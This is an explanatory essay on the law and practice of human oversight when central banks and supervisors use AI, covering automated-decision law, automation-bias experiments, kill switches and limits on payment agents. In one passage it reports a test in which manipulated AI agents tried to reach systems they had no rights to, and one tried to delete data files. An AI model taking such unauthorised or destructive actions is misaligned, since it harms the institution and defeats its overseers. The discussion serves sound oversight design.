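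AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) traces the majority's test to an earlier immigration case, in which a tribunal member had clearly reached a conclusion and the judges had to decide only when it became final. Kerr objected to turning a remark made in that setting into a general test. The majority replied that the test described what decisions generally involve, but accepted that it might not suit every issue. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

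The majority's rule prevents a computer error from binding the state, but here it also let the agency that made the error keep the benefit. The two judges said such a case was "unlikely to arise very often". Kerr pointed out in 2018 that this was doubtful, and it is more doubtful now because officials can have a language model draft a letter in seconds.

Suppose a supervisor's drafting tool produces a letter wrongly telling a bank that it may pay a dividend, and an official sends it unread. On the majority's view, the supervisor might be able to argue that it never made a decision. But if the letter wrongly ordered the bank to stop paying dividends, the bank could use the same argument to claim that no valid order existed. An authority that wants courts to uphold its orders therefore has a self-interested reason to make sure someone reads them before they are sent.

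The judges also discussed a case in which an authority decided something without thinking about it. Two organisers had applied to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day, and by granting one permit the local council also refused the other. The supervisors who have time to read only the 40 filings that a model ranked as riskiest out of 200 are in a slightly similar position. But the council had to answer both applications, while a supervisor usually has no duty to read a particular filing in a particular week. A bank among the other 160 would therefore struggle to show that anyone had made a decision about it.

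### What Australia has done since

A legislature can avoid the argument about mental processes by passing a law that treats a program's output as the agency's decision. Kerr's example was the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which covered a register run by Australia's securities regulator. Such a law settles who made the decision, but the decision may still be a bad one.

Australia has moved slowly towards a general law. After a royal commission condemned Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, the government accepted that it should consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024. From 10 December 2026, a separate change to the Privacy Act will require organisations covered by the Act to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions about individuals that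 programs make or substantially help to make. The change does not settle whether a decision made without human thought is valid.

### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule covers profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's characteristics or predict their behaviour. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.

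In an opinion on planned changes to data protection rules, the European Central Bank (2026) explains that it follows Regulation 2018/1725, which governs EU institutions, while national central banks and supervisors follow the GDPR. When the ECB and these national authorities handle personal data jointly, both laws apply. Article 24 of Regulation 2018/1725 repeats Article 22 of the GDPR almost word for word, except that only EU law, and not a member state's law, can authorise an automated decision. The changes to both laws were still proposals in March 2026, and the ECB wanted the two laws to stay aligned.

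The judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) makes it much riskier for an authority to try to avoid both articles by having an official approve whatever the software recommends. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA to explain its data, it gave her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

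The court said Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. It held that calculating the score met all three conditions when the lender "draws strongly" on the result, because "decision" was broad enough to include a probability, SCHUFA produced that probability automatically, and a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

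The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its score. The lender might have that duty but would lack the information to fulfil it.

### Testing a supervisory score

These rules protect living people, so they do not cover a score for a bank. If a model wrongly rates a bank as close to failure, the bank cannot rely on Article 22 or Article 24, even if the supervisor follows the rating without question. A one-person financial advice firm may be in a stronger position, because a score for the firm is also information about its owner.

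The rules matter most when supervisors judge individuals. Before someone joins the board of a large euro-area bank, the European Central Bank (ECB) assesses whether they are "fit and proper", meaning competent and honest enough for the post. The ECB's *Decision (EU) 2017/935* (2017) delegates the power to adopt fit-and-proper decisions. The ECB has built a tool called Heimdall that reads candidates' questionnaires and flags possible problems. A flag that points an official to a particular answer is probably harmless under these rules.

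A different tool might give every candidate a score out of 100. Officials might sign each decision but reject almost everyone who scores below 40. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score could itself be the decision, because it comes straight from the software and can keep someone out of a job. The ECB would then need one of the exceptions. It has no contract with the candidate, and consent means little when refusing it could end the application. The regulation that gives the ECB its supervisory tasks does not expressly permit automated decisions. The tool would therefore probably be unlawful unless officials gave the score much less weight.

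The ECB could reasonably reply that SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, and that much of the court's concern was that a person might be unable to get an explanation from either. An authority that builds its own tool holds both the score and the explanation. But the three conditions do not mention how many organisations take part, and the same problem could arise if an outside company supplied the score or the ECB produced it for a national supervisor.

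Much would depend on what "strongly" means. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the SCHUFA ruling rests on a German court's factual finding about how lenders behaved. An authority could collect the same kind of evidence about itself by counting how often its officials depart from the score. If they followed it in 97 cases out of 100, they might be rubber-stamping it, but careful officials would also agree with an accurate model most of the time. Cases where the file contained good evidence against the score would reveal more, particularly as experiments have found that reviewers often defer to a machine. If officials followed the score in those cases too, the authority would have trouble arguing that a human had decided.

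### Reasons and the right to be heard

Data protection law gives banks little help, but they have strong procedural rights. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to see their file, to receive reasons for a decision, and to be heard before an EU institution takes a measure against them. Under the ECB's supervisory regulation, it must normally hear a bank before deciding, and may base its decision only on objections the bank has been able to comment on. In an emergency, the ECB can act first and hear the bank afterwards.

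The hearing is a practical safeguard as well as a courtesy. In the earlier hypothetical, a PRA tool missed a board's discussion of a liquidity breach because the minutes were in a scanned annex. The bank was most likely to know where those minutes were. If the supervisor had sent it the draft finding and the list of papers searched, the bank could have pointed to the annex before anyone accused its board of neglect. Supervisors also often criticise banks informally, in ways that never become legal decisions and carry no formal right to a hearing. An authority that uses AI to prepare such criticism would be wise to let the bank respond anyway.

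The reasons for a decision have to be full enough for the recipient to decide whether to challenge it and for a court to review it. In 2020 the EU's General Court annulled fines that the ECB had imposed on Crédit Agricole and two of its subsidiaries, because the ECB had not adequately explained how it arrived at the amounts. No AI was involved, but an official who took the size of a fine from a model and could not explain the calculation would face the same objection. *Evolving AI based automation* (Galetta and Hofmann, 2023) treats detailed reasons as central to making automated public decisions lawful in the EU.

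How much an official has to explain depends on what the model contributed. If it found a sentence on page 212 of a board paper, the official can read the page and cite it. The model then drops out of the reasons, much as a search engine would. A score is harder to deal with because there may be no page to cite. An official who relied on one should be able to say:

- which facts about this bank or person went into the model, and whether anyone checked them;
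- what the score measures, and how often similar scores have been wrong;
- which facts pushed this score up or down;
- what other evidence the official considered, and whether the decision would stand without the score.

An official who can't answer the last question doesn't know how much of the decision came from the model, so the reasons are likely to be incomplete.

In 2025 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula does not meet that standard, and disclosing the code would rarely be enough. It may help to tell someone how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

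A company may need a working copy of a model to challenge a decision based on it. NICE, the public body that advises the health service on which medicines to fund, assessed a drug made by Eisai with an economic model in a spreadsheet and gave the company only a read-only copy. In 2008 the English Court of Appeal held that fairness required a working version, so that Eisai could change the assumptions and test the results. A bank could make a similar argument about a supervisor's risk model, though the supervisor would have stronger reasons to refuse if the model contained other banks' confidential data or if disclosure would help banks to game it.

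Giving reasons for automated decisions takes time, which may cancel some of the savings from automation. Maxwell and Tomlinson describe a British court that acknowledged this but held that "simple fairness" required reasons anyway. Sales (2023), in *Information Law and Automated Governance*, points out that authorities can program automated processes to leave a good audit trail for later review. Human officials, by contrast, may misremember their reasons or improve them afterwards. A log of inputs and outputs can help explain a decision, but somebody still has to say why the result justified it.

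### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept a version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect in February 2026. They generally permit significant decisions based solely on automated processing, although tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about someone's health or religion. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

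Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act sets no minimum time for a review and does not list what a reviewer must read, but ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. For now, the Act does not settle whether an FCA official is meaningfully involved if they take twenty seconds to approve a recommendation against a job applicant at a regulated firm.

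The change also affects what an organisation gains by adding a reviewer. Under the old rule, human involvement could make an otherwise forbidden decision lawful. In most cases, it now determines whether the person affected gets the extra safeguards. A regulator could avoid much of the argument over whether a human made the decision by offering those safeguards whenever a model has played a large part.

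The Act changed data protection law but not the rules on delegation. Data protection law may allow the FCA to automate a decision, but the FCA still needs a legal power to let software make it, and its statute refers to committees, officers and staff. Wood reports that the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, has included automated decision-making in the public sector in its latest programme of work, so this area may change too.

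### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on those who build and use AI systems, and the heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

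Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight bodies. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) reports that the human oversight obligations for the Annex III uses are otherwise unchanged.

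Annex III has no entry for monetary policy or banking supervision. The European Central Bank (2026) notes in its opinion on the postponement that the models banks use to calculate their capital requirements are not high-risk, while systems that score people's creditworthiness are. Applying the wording to the work of central banks and supervisors gives the following results.

| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
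|---|---|---|
| Forecasting inflation | No | Annex III has no matching entry |
| Scoring a bank's financial health | No | The entry on credit scoring covers people, not companies |
| Analysing reports of suspected money laundering in a financial intelligence unit | Generally no | The Act's preamble keeps this administrative work out of the law enforcement category |
| Scoring candidates for a bank's board | Unclear | Annex III covers the evaluation of job candidates, but the supervisor is not the employer |
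| Filtering applications for jobs at the central bank | Yes | Annex III covers recruitment |

A central bank may therefore owe stricter legal duties for the software that sorts its job applications than for a model that helps decide whether a bank can stay open. This is because the Act focuses on people's safety and fundamental rights, so its high-risk label is a poor guide to which of a supervisor's tools could do the most damage.

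The ECB also wrote in its opinion that it does not need to apply the AI Act "in its supervision", referring to its supervision of banks, where other authorities enforce the Act. This statement does not exempt the ECB's own software, because the Act's definition of a "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system, includes public authorities. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, notes that public authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system.

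The duty to support staff's understanding of AI extends beyond high-risk systems. The original Act required organisations to ensure that staff who operate their AI systems have sufficient AI literacy. Since the 2026 changes, organisations must instead take measures to help staff develop that literacy. A central bank whose supervisors use a chatbot to search board papers must therefore take steps to train them, but it no longer has to guarantee how much they understand.

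## What a human reviewer can and cannot catch

An official can read a file, sign the decision and meet the legal tests of human involvement without noticing that the AI was wrong. Human review, in which a person examines an AI output and can reject or change it before it takes effect, is supposed to catch such errors. How many it catches depends on the reviewer's working conditions and on which cases reach the reviewer.

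### What a reviewer needs

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls oversight meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The Board wrote these practices for financial firms, but the test works just as well for a supervisor's own staff.

To catch errors, a reviewer first needs to know what the tool is for and how it tends to fail. The supervisor who wrongly accused a bank's board of ignoring a liquidity breach needed to know only that the search tool could not read scanned pages. An overall accuracy figure would have helped much less, because the supervisor could not have used it to work out which answers to distrust.

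The reviewer also needs the source material behind the output. Someone who sees only a summary of a board pack can spot a clumsy sentence or an implausible number, but not an omission. Checking the summary against the pack takes time, and an authority that has counted on large savings from AI may not have budgeted for it.

Reviewers can have formal authority to override a model but little practical ability to do so. If an analyst can accept a risk score with one click but needs a written justification and a manager's signature to reject it, the procedure favours accepting the score. Some extra work is reasonable, since the institution wants to know why its staff disagree with a model, but it could ask for a sentence of explanation whether they accept or reject the score.

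The hardest condition to meet is that overriding the tool should carry no penalty. If a supervisor dismisses a warning about a bank and the bank fails, any inquiry will find a record showing that the tool was right and the supervisor ignored it. If the supervisor follows a false warning instead, the result is probably a wasted visit to a sound bank, which nobody will investigate. A cautious supervisor will therefore learn to agree with the tool when it raises an alarm. Targets can have the opposite effect, because a team that has to clear a fixed number of alerts each day will find reasons to dismiss them. The FSB sensibly suggests measuring and rewarding the quality of oversight decisions, but somebody has to judge that quality before anyone knows which banks will fail.

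Chadwick and colleagues warn central banks against "a superficial approval step after an AI system has already shaped the decision". In supervision, a model might pick the relevant documents, rank the concerns and draft the finding before an official sees anything. The official can then agree by clicking a button, but disagreeing means redoing much of the work, starting with documents the model left out.

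Requiring the official to write down a provisional view before seeing the model's answer can reduce this problem. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and similar techniques on 199 people and found that they reduced overreliance on AI compared with simply showing an explanation. Participants tended to dislike the techniques that helped most. A supervisor could use the method for the few most important findings, but probably not for every alert.

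### 114 flags and four missed firms

A simple example shows how much a reviewer can add. Suppose an authority supervises 1,000 firms, of which 20 are in trouble. A tool flags 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 sound firms. It finds 80% of the troubled firms and clears 90% of the sound ones, which is decent by most standards, but only 16 of its 114 flags, or 14%, are correct. Sound firms are so much more common than troubled ones that even a modest error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

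Reviewing each flag for 10 minutes takes 19 hours in total. At 30 minutes each, the review takes 57 hours, or about a week and a half of one person's time, so if the tool runs every week, it needs more than one full-time employee. Ten minutes might be enough to notice that a firm had typed a figure in the wrong column, but probably not to read the firm's last two returns and call the supervisor who knows it.

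The table compares four ways of handling the flags. The careful reviewer is hypothetical, and recognises 88 of the 98 false alarms but also dismisses one of the 16 true alarms.

| Reviewer | Firms sent for closer examination | Of those, in trouble | Troubled firms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114 | 16 | 4 |
| Accepts every flag by habit | 114 | 16 | 4 |
| Dismisses every flag by habit | 0 | 0 | 20 |
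| Careful | 25 | 15 | 5 |

A reviewer who accepts every flag adds only a signature and takes up to 57 hours. A reviewer who dismisses every flag is more dangerous and may be harder to detect, because dismissal is correct for 98 of the 114 flags, or 86%. A manager who looked only at that percentage might mistake the habit for good judgement.

With the careful reviewer, 60% of the firms that go on to closer examination are in trouble, up from 14%, and 88 sound firms avoid an unnecessary investigation. But the number of missed firms rises from four to five, because the reviewer also clears one troubled firm. Someone who sees only the flagged firms can remove firms from the list but can't add any, so this kind of review can never reduce the number of troubled firms that the tool missed.

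Those four firms are among the 886 that the tool did not flag. Reading all 886 files at 30 minutes each would take 443 hours, which defeats the purpose of having the tool. Reading a random sample of 50 would take 25 hours, but the chance that it includes even one of the four is only about 21%. The authority will do better with sources that do not depend on the tool, such as complaints, auditors' reports and the concerns of supervisors who know the firms. It could also set the tool to flag more firms, but this would produce more false alarms and leave supervisors less time for each flagged firm.

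### Accountability before the decision

The four missed firms are a simple example of a problem that also affects monetary policy. Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, argues that accountability has to begin "upstream", where AI helps select and shape the evidence, because a system can influence a decision without making it. The European Central Bank, for example, uses machine learning to forecast inflation and assess the risks around the forecast as new data arrive. Its policymakers still make every decision, but the forecasts and scenarios they see affect which options they consider.

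Mustacchi therefore takes only limited reassurance from the usual distinction between AI that supports decisions and AI that makes them. She grants that humans at the ECB are in control, but asks "in control of what?" An official who accepts or rejects a final recommendation has little control over the scenarios the model left out. When AI plays a material role in an analysis, she wants the institution to be able to trace that role back from the decision and identify who reviewed the output and who took responsibility for using it.

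Central bank economists have always decided which charts a committee sees, and a chart left out of a briefing is as invisible to the committee as a firm left off a list. The committee could never trace all of those choices, but it can ask an economist why a chart is missing. When software makes the selection, the committee will get an answer only if staff have recorded what the software selected and why somebody trusted the selection. AI can also discard far more material than an economist could read, so it makes more of these choices and fewer people notice them.

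This argument depends largely on what counts as "material". Tracing a language model's contribution would waste time if the model only corrected the spelling in a briefing. But a model that reduces 300 reports from businesses to the two pages that a rate-setting committee reads has a material role, even if the committee doesn't know it was used. One practical test is whether a different output could have changed what the decision-makers discussed.

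Moving accountability to an earlier stage also changes who should review. The committee sees only the result, so the economists who own the tool have to check the selection. They can do this by comparing what the tool selected with what a colleague would have selected from the same pile. They have to make the comparison before the meeting and include a sample of the reports the tool rejected as well as those it kept.

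### How well people check machines

Governments required human oversight of algorithms before they had much evidence that it worked. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and some demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded from the existing research that people were mostly unable to do what the policies expected. The policies could even do harm, because nominal human oversight could make a faulty algorithm look acceptable.

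In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without an aid, although both groups could see the same gauges. A supervisor might similarly miss warning signs in a firm's file because a tool had not flagged the firm.

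*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether people follow an algorithm more often than a human expert. Participants made decisions about teachers' jobs using a prediction from one or the other, along with evidence that contradicted it. None of the experiments, which involved 605 citizens, another 904 citizens and 1,345 civil servants, found that participants followed the algorithm more often.

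The second and third experiments also tested "selective adherence", the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The 904 citizens showed this tendency, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert, but the civil servants did not. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the scandal's effect from other differences between civil servants and citizens, and any such effect may fade.

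The Dutch results show that people treat an algorithm's advice much as they treat an expert's. People may defer too much to both, so the results don't show that they check algorithms well. Later experiments have mostly tested the more practical question of how the quality of decisions changes when the algorithm is wrong.

Even experienced reviewers can be misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists examined and rated breast scans with suggestions they believed came from AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

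Language models produce similar errors but word them more persuasively. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had received 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73% on average, against 85% for the group with correct advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 21. The trial was small and did not compare trained physicians with untrained ones, so the training may have helped, but it did not make the physicians reliable at catching errors.

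In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) had a much larger sample of 1,372 people answer reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant available, and secretly controlled whether the assistant was right. In the first of three experiments, access to a correct assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points over working alone, and access to a faulty one lowered it by 15. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. In a later experiment, paying for correct answers and giving feedback improved scores, but a faulty assistant still hurt performance. The FSB's proposal to reward careful review may therefore help, but an authority should not expect incentives to solve the problem.

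The design of the task matters too. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because saying "correct" was less work. People who were sceptical of AI found more errors than people who liked it. An authority could therefore let reviewers report a problem without having to fix it on the spot, and avoid leaving all the checking to the team that asked for the tool.

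None of these experiments used bank supervisors, who may have known a firm for years and can phone its finance director. But the participants knew researchers were studying them, and most had only a few cases to review. A supervisor on the ninetieth flag of the week, after a long run of false alarms, has more reason to stop checking.

Human review can also make good results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that humans working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to beat both when the human was better at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Reviewers therefore add most when they have information the model lacks, such as that a firm's cash fell because it had just bought a competitor.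 If they have only the same numbers as the model, and the model handles those well, their overrides may do more harm than good.

Newer research confirms Green's doubt about whether people can catch errors unaided, but revises the explanation. Ordinary deference to a source that is usually right seems to be enough to make people miss a mistake, without any special awe of machines. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review. The FSB now asks firms to assess whether their overseers are effective, which meets part of the first requirement but involves no public review.

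A supervisor could cheaply test how well its reviewers catch AI errors. Airport security services test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Similarly, a supervisor could plant a few wrong flags and false summaries among the real ones, count how many its reviewers catch, and withdraw the planted cases before they affect any firm. If reviewers caught only two out of ten, that would suggest that human review, the supervisor's main safeguard, misses most errors of this kind.

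### The moral crumple zone

The person who misses the error may still get the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what the system did, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

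One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made serious mistakes, partly because they relied on misleading instruments that other people had designed.

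A supervisor with 114 flags and ten minutes for each is in a comparable position. If the supervisor clears one of the 16 troubled firms and it then fails, the supervisor's name will be in the record. The names of those who decided that ten minutes was enough, or who chose a tool with 98 false alarms, may not be. The executive accountable for the whole arrangement should explain those choices.

A reviewer who had half an hour, the full file and a clear warning, but approved the finding without reading it, was not a crumple zone. The five conditions help to distinguish this kind of case from a real crumple zone. If they were met, it is fair to ask the reviewer what went wrong. Otherwise, whoever set up the review should be asked.

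### The dispute over "human in the loop"

In May 2026, some regulators warned publicly that having a human check individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI (Alexander, 2026). They thought it more important to keep overall accountability, and wanted firms to make somebody responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as firms would have done before AI. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* attributes these views to executives at the Bank of England and the FSB, but another version of the article names the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) in place of the FSB, so the second institution is uncertain.

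The following month, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, made a narrower argument about AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision. In *Agents of change*, a speech at the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, she said that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do was "unlikely to be realistic" and that more sophisticated accountability frameworks might be needed (Breeden, 2026, quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon). Her examples were agents that shop and agents that trade.

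Industry had been telling the Bank something similar. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026), participants from firms said that agents challenged the concept of a human in the loop, and that understanding exactly how a complex model turns inputs into outputs was no longer a tenable way to check it. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record members of a public-private forum saying that keeping a human in the loop might come under growing strain. Firms have an interest in this conclusion because reviewers cost money, but the experiments on error-catching also point to it.

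Other official documents besides the brief by Chadwick and colleagues still recommend human review. According to the Bank of England's minutes for June, the consortium's workshop on explaining generative AI listed a human in the loop among the useful features, along with adversarial testing and auditable documentation of decisions. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FSB kept human oversight as the tenth of its 12 practices in the final version, published on 15 October.

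The two camps are closer than the headline suggests, because the FSB does not equate human oversight with approving each output. Its consultation report describes six forms of it:

- A human in the loop approves every decision, which suits cases where accuracy matters more than speed.
- A human on the loop steps in periodically, or when the system reports low confidence.
- A human in command sets the guardrails and decides how much autonomy the system gets.
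- "AI in the loop" means that software watches for problems and alerts people, who stay in control.
- A kill switch halts or restricts the system.
- Contestability lets the people affected appeal.

There is still disagreement about how far institutions can rely on approval of each output. The critics are right that it cannot be the main control over a large volume of output. In the example of the 1,000 firms, even a careful reviewer could do nothing about the four that the tool missed, and only the person responsible for the whole process could have provided another way to find them.

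But the critics were talking about financial firms. A public authority has an additional reason to keep a person involved in individual cases, because the law generally requires an official to consider the matter when the authority bars someone from a bank's board or takes away a licence. Overall accountability for a well-run process does not replace that requirement. Such accountability works better for meeting summaries, data checks and the first sorting of alerts, where an authority can accept some errors if it knows roughly how many there are and can correct them.

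The critics' position also risks reducing "overall accountability" to a senior executive signing an annual statement about a process whose output nobody checks. Accountability for the process is as superficial as the approval step it replaced unless that executive regularly sees results from planted errors, overrides and missed cases.

### Agents that act too fast for review

A person cannot review each decision when an agent acts faster than the person can read. Payments are an example, because a bank's cash manager makes many small decisions all day. Each bank has limited cash in the payment system at any moment. If it pays too early, it may run short when an urgent payment arrives, and if it waits too long, it holds up other banks that are counting on the money.

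In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested whether a general-purpose model could manage a bank's cash for payments by asking a ChatGPT reasoning model what it would do in simulated situations. In one, the bank had $10 available and two $1 payments waiting, and an urgent $10 payment might soon arrive. Sending either small payment would have left too little for the urgent one, and the agent recommended holding both back. Across the scenarios, it kept a reserve, put urgent payments first and balanced speed against the use of cash much as a prudent human would, without any special training in payments.

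Aldasoro and Desai conclude that routine cash management could be automated, and they discuss the safeguards that central banks and supervisors might need. The result is impressive for an untrained agent, but the scenarios were too short and tidy to show much about what an agent would do if another bank's systems failed and half the expected money did not arrive. In the test the agent only made recommendations, so a person could have read every one, but this would not be practical in a live system. If an agent handled 20,000 payments a day, a person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 55 hours to check one day's work.

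An authority or a bank that wants to use such an agent has to control it in other ways, and limits set in advance are the most important. The FSB suggests defining which actions an agent may never take and which need human approval, such as payments above a certain value. It also suggests giving agents no direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the transaction, although this loses much of the speed. A rule that a human must approve any payment above £1 million would not stop an agent from sending 500 payments of £900,000, or £450 million in total. The rule needs a second limit on the running total, and the payment system should enforce both, since an agent that has misread its instructions may also misread its limits.

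Testing by a large life insurer, which DIGIT describes from the FSB's final report, shows why permissions matter more than review here. People could manipulate the insurer's AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no right to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. Denying the agent permission to delete files would have prevented any deletion, while a reviewer who read the log an hour later would have learned of it too late.

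The second substitute is sampling, in which staff can examine 200 of the 20,000 payments each day and look for patterns. If the agent handles 2% of payments badly, a random sample of 200 will almost certainly include some of them. If it makes only two disastrous decisions in a day, the sample has about a 2% chance of including either. Sampling therefore works for common faults, but the limits have to contain the rare and expensive ones. Reviewers can improve the odds by also checking the largest payments and those the agent delayed longest.

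Finally, somebody needs a way to stop the agent. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the Bank is considering them for AI trading. A payment agent is harder to stop than a trading program, because halting payments can leave others short of cash within the hour, while halting trading may lose the bank some profit. The FSB allows for the system to hand work back to people step by step instead of shutting down completely, but this requires people who can still do the work. The FSB lists the loss of staff skills among the risks of AI, and a cash manager who has watched an agent for three years may be slow to take over when it fails. Regular practice without the agent would help, as it does for pilots who fly by hand.

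A stop button also needs someone or something to decide when to press it. A person can't watch 20,000 payments, so the alarm will probably come from software. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the FSB as moving towards AI monitoring because reviewing each decision "does not scale". The FSB's own wording is less blunt: AI monitoring may become warranted as firms use AI in more places. The monitor can have its own blind spots, and it may share the agent's if both run on the same model. Simple alarms that do not use AI, such as one triggered when the bank's available cash falls below a fixed amount, make a good backstop because staff can predict exactly when they will go off.

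The FSB holds that institutions and individuals stay accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. For a payment agent, the person on duty can be asked whether they responded to an alarm, but cannot reasonably be expected to justify the 14,000th payment of the day. The executive who approved the agent has to explain why the limits were set where they were, what the samples had shown, and how long the most recent attempt to stop the agent took.

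## Listing AI uses and ranking them by risk

An executive must know that an AI tool exists before limiting it or arranging for someone to stop it. Central bank executives may not know about every tool, because business areas often start AI projects on their own. The usual remedy is an AI register, which lists the institution's AI uses with details of each. Chadwick and colleagues, who call it an inventory, think a central bank needs one before it can manage AI risk coherently. Their case is strong, because nobody can own, test or audit an unrecorded use.

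The BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025), written by risk managers from central banks in the Americas, recommends ten actions. An inventory of AI uses comes fourth, after a committee, a set of principles and a governance framework. That order may suit a central bank that has barely begun to use AI. Where staff already use it every day, the committee would be writing rules without knowing which tools they use, and even a rough list would help it decide which rules to write first.

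### What an entry should record

Chadwick and colleagues would list pilots and purchased systems as well as models the central bank built itself, and would record eight fields for each. The table fills them in for the hypothetical tool that searched a bank's board papers and could not read scanned pages.

| Field | What it makes possible | Entry for the board-paper search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Staff know whom to ask, and whom to tell about a fault | A named manager in regulatory technology |
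| Purpose | Others can notice when staff use the tool for something else | Finding passages in papers that banks have sent |
| Data | The institution can restrict access and trace the damage after a leak | Confidential board papers |
| Model type | Testers can choose suitable tests | Language model from an outside supplier |
| Role in the decision | Risk managers can judge how much harm an error would do | Points supervisors to pages, which they then read |
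| Risk level | Staff know which controls apply | Low |
| Validation | Users can see what testers tried and what they left out | Tested on typed pages only |
| Human oversight | Everyone knows who should catch an error, and how | Supervisor opens the papers before reporting that something is missing |

A supervisor who had read the last two rows would have looked for scanned annexes before accusing the bank's board of neglect. The model type is also useful when a supplier finds a fault in one of its models, because the central bank can search the register for every tool built on that model instead of emailing forty team leaders. For that search to work, the entry also needs the supplier's name and the model's version, which are not among the eight fields.

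### Sorting by data and by decision

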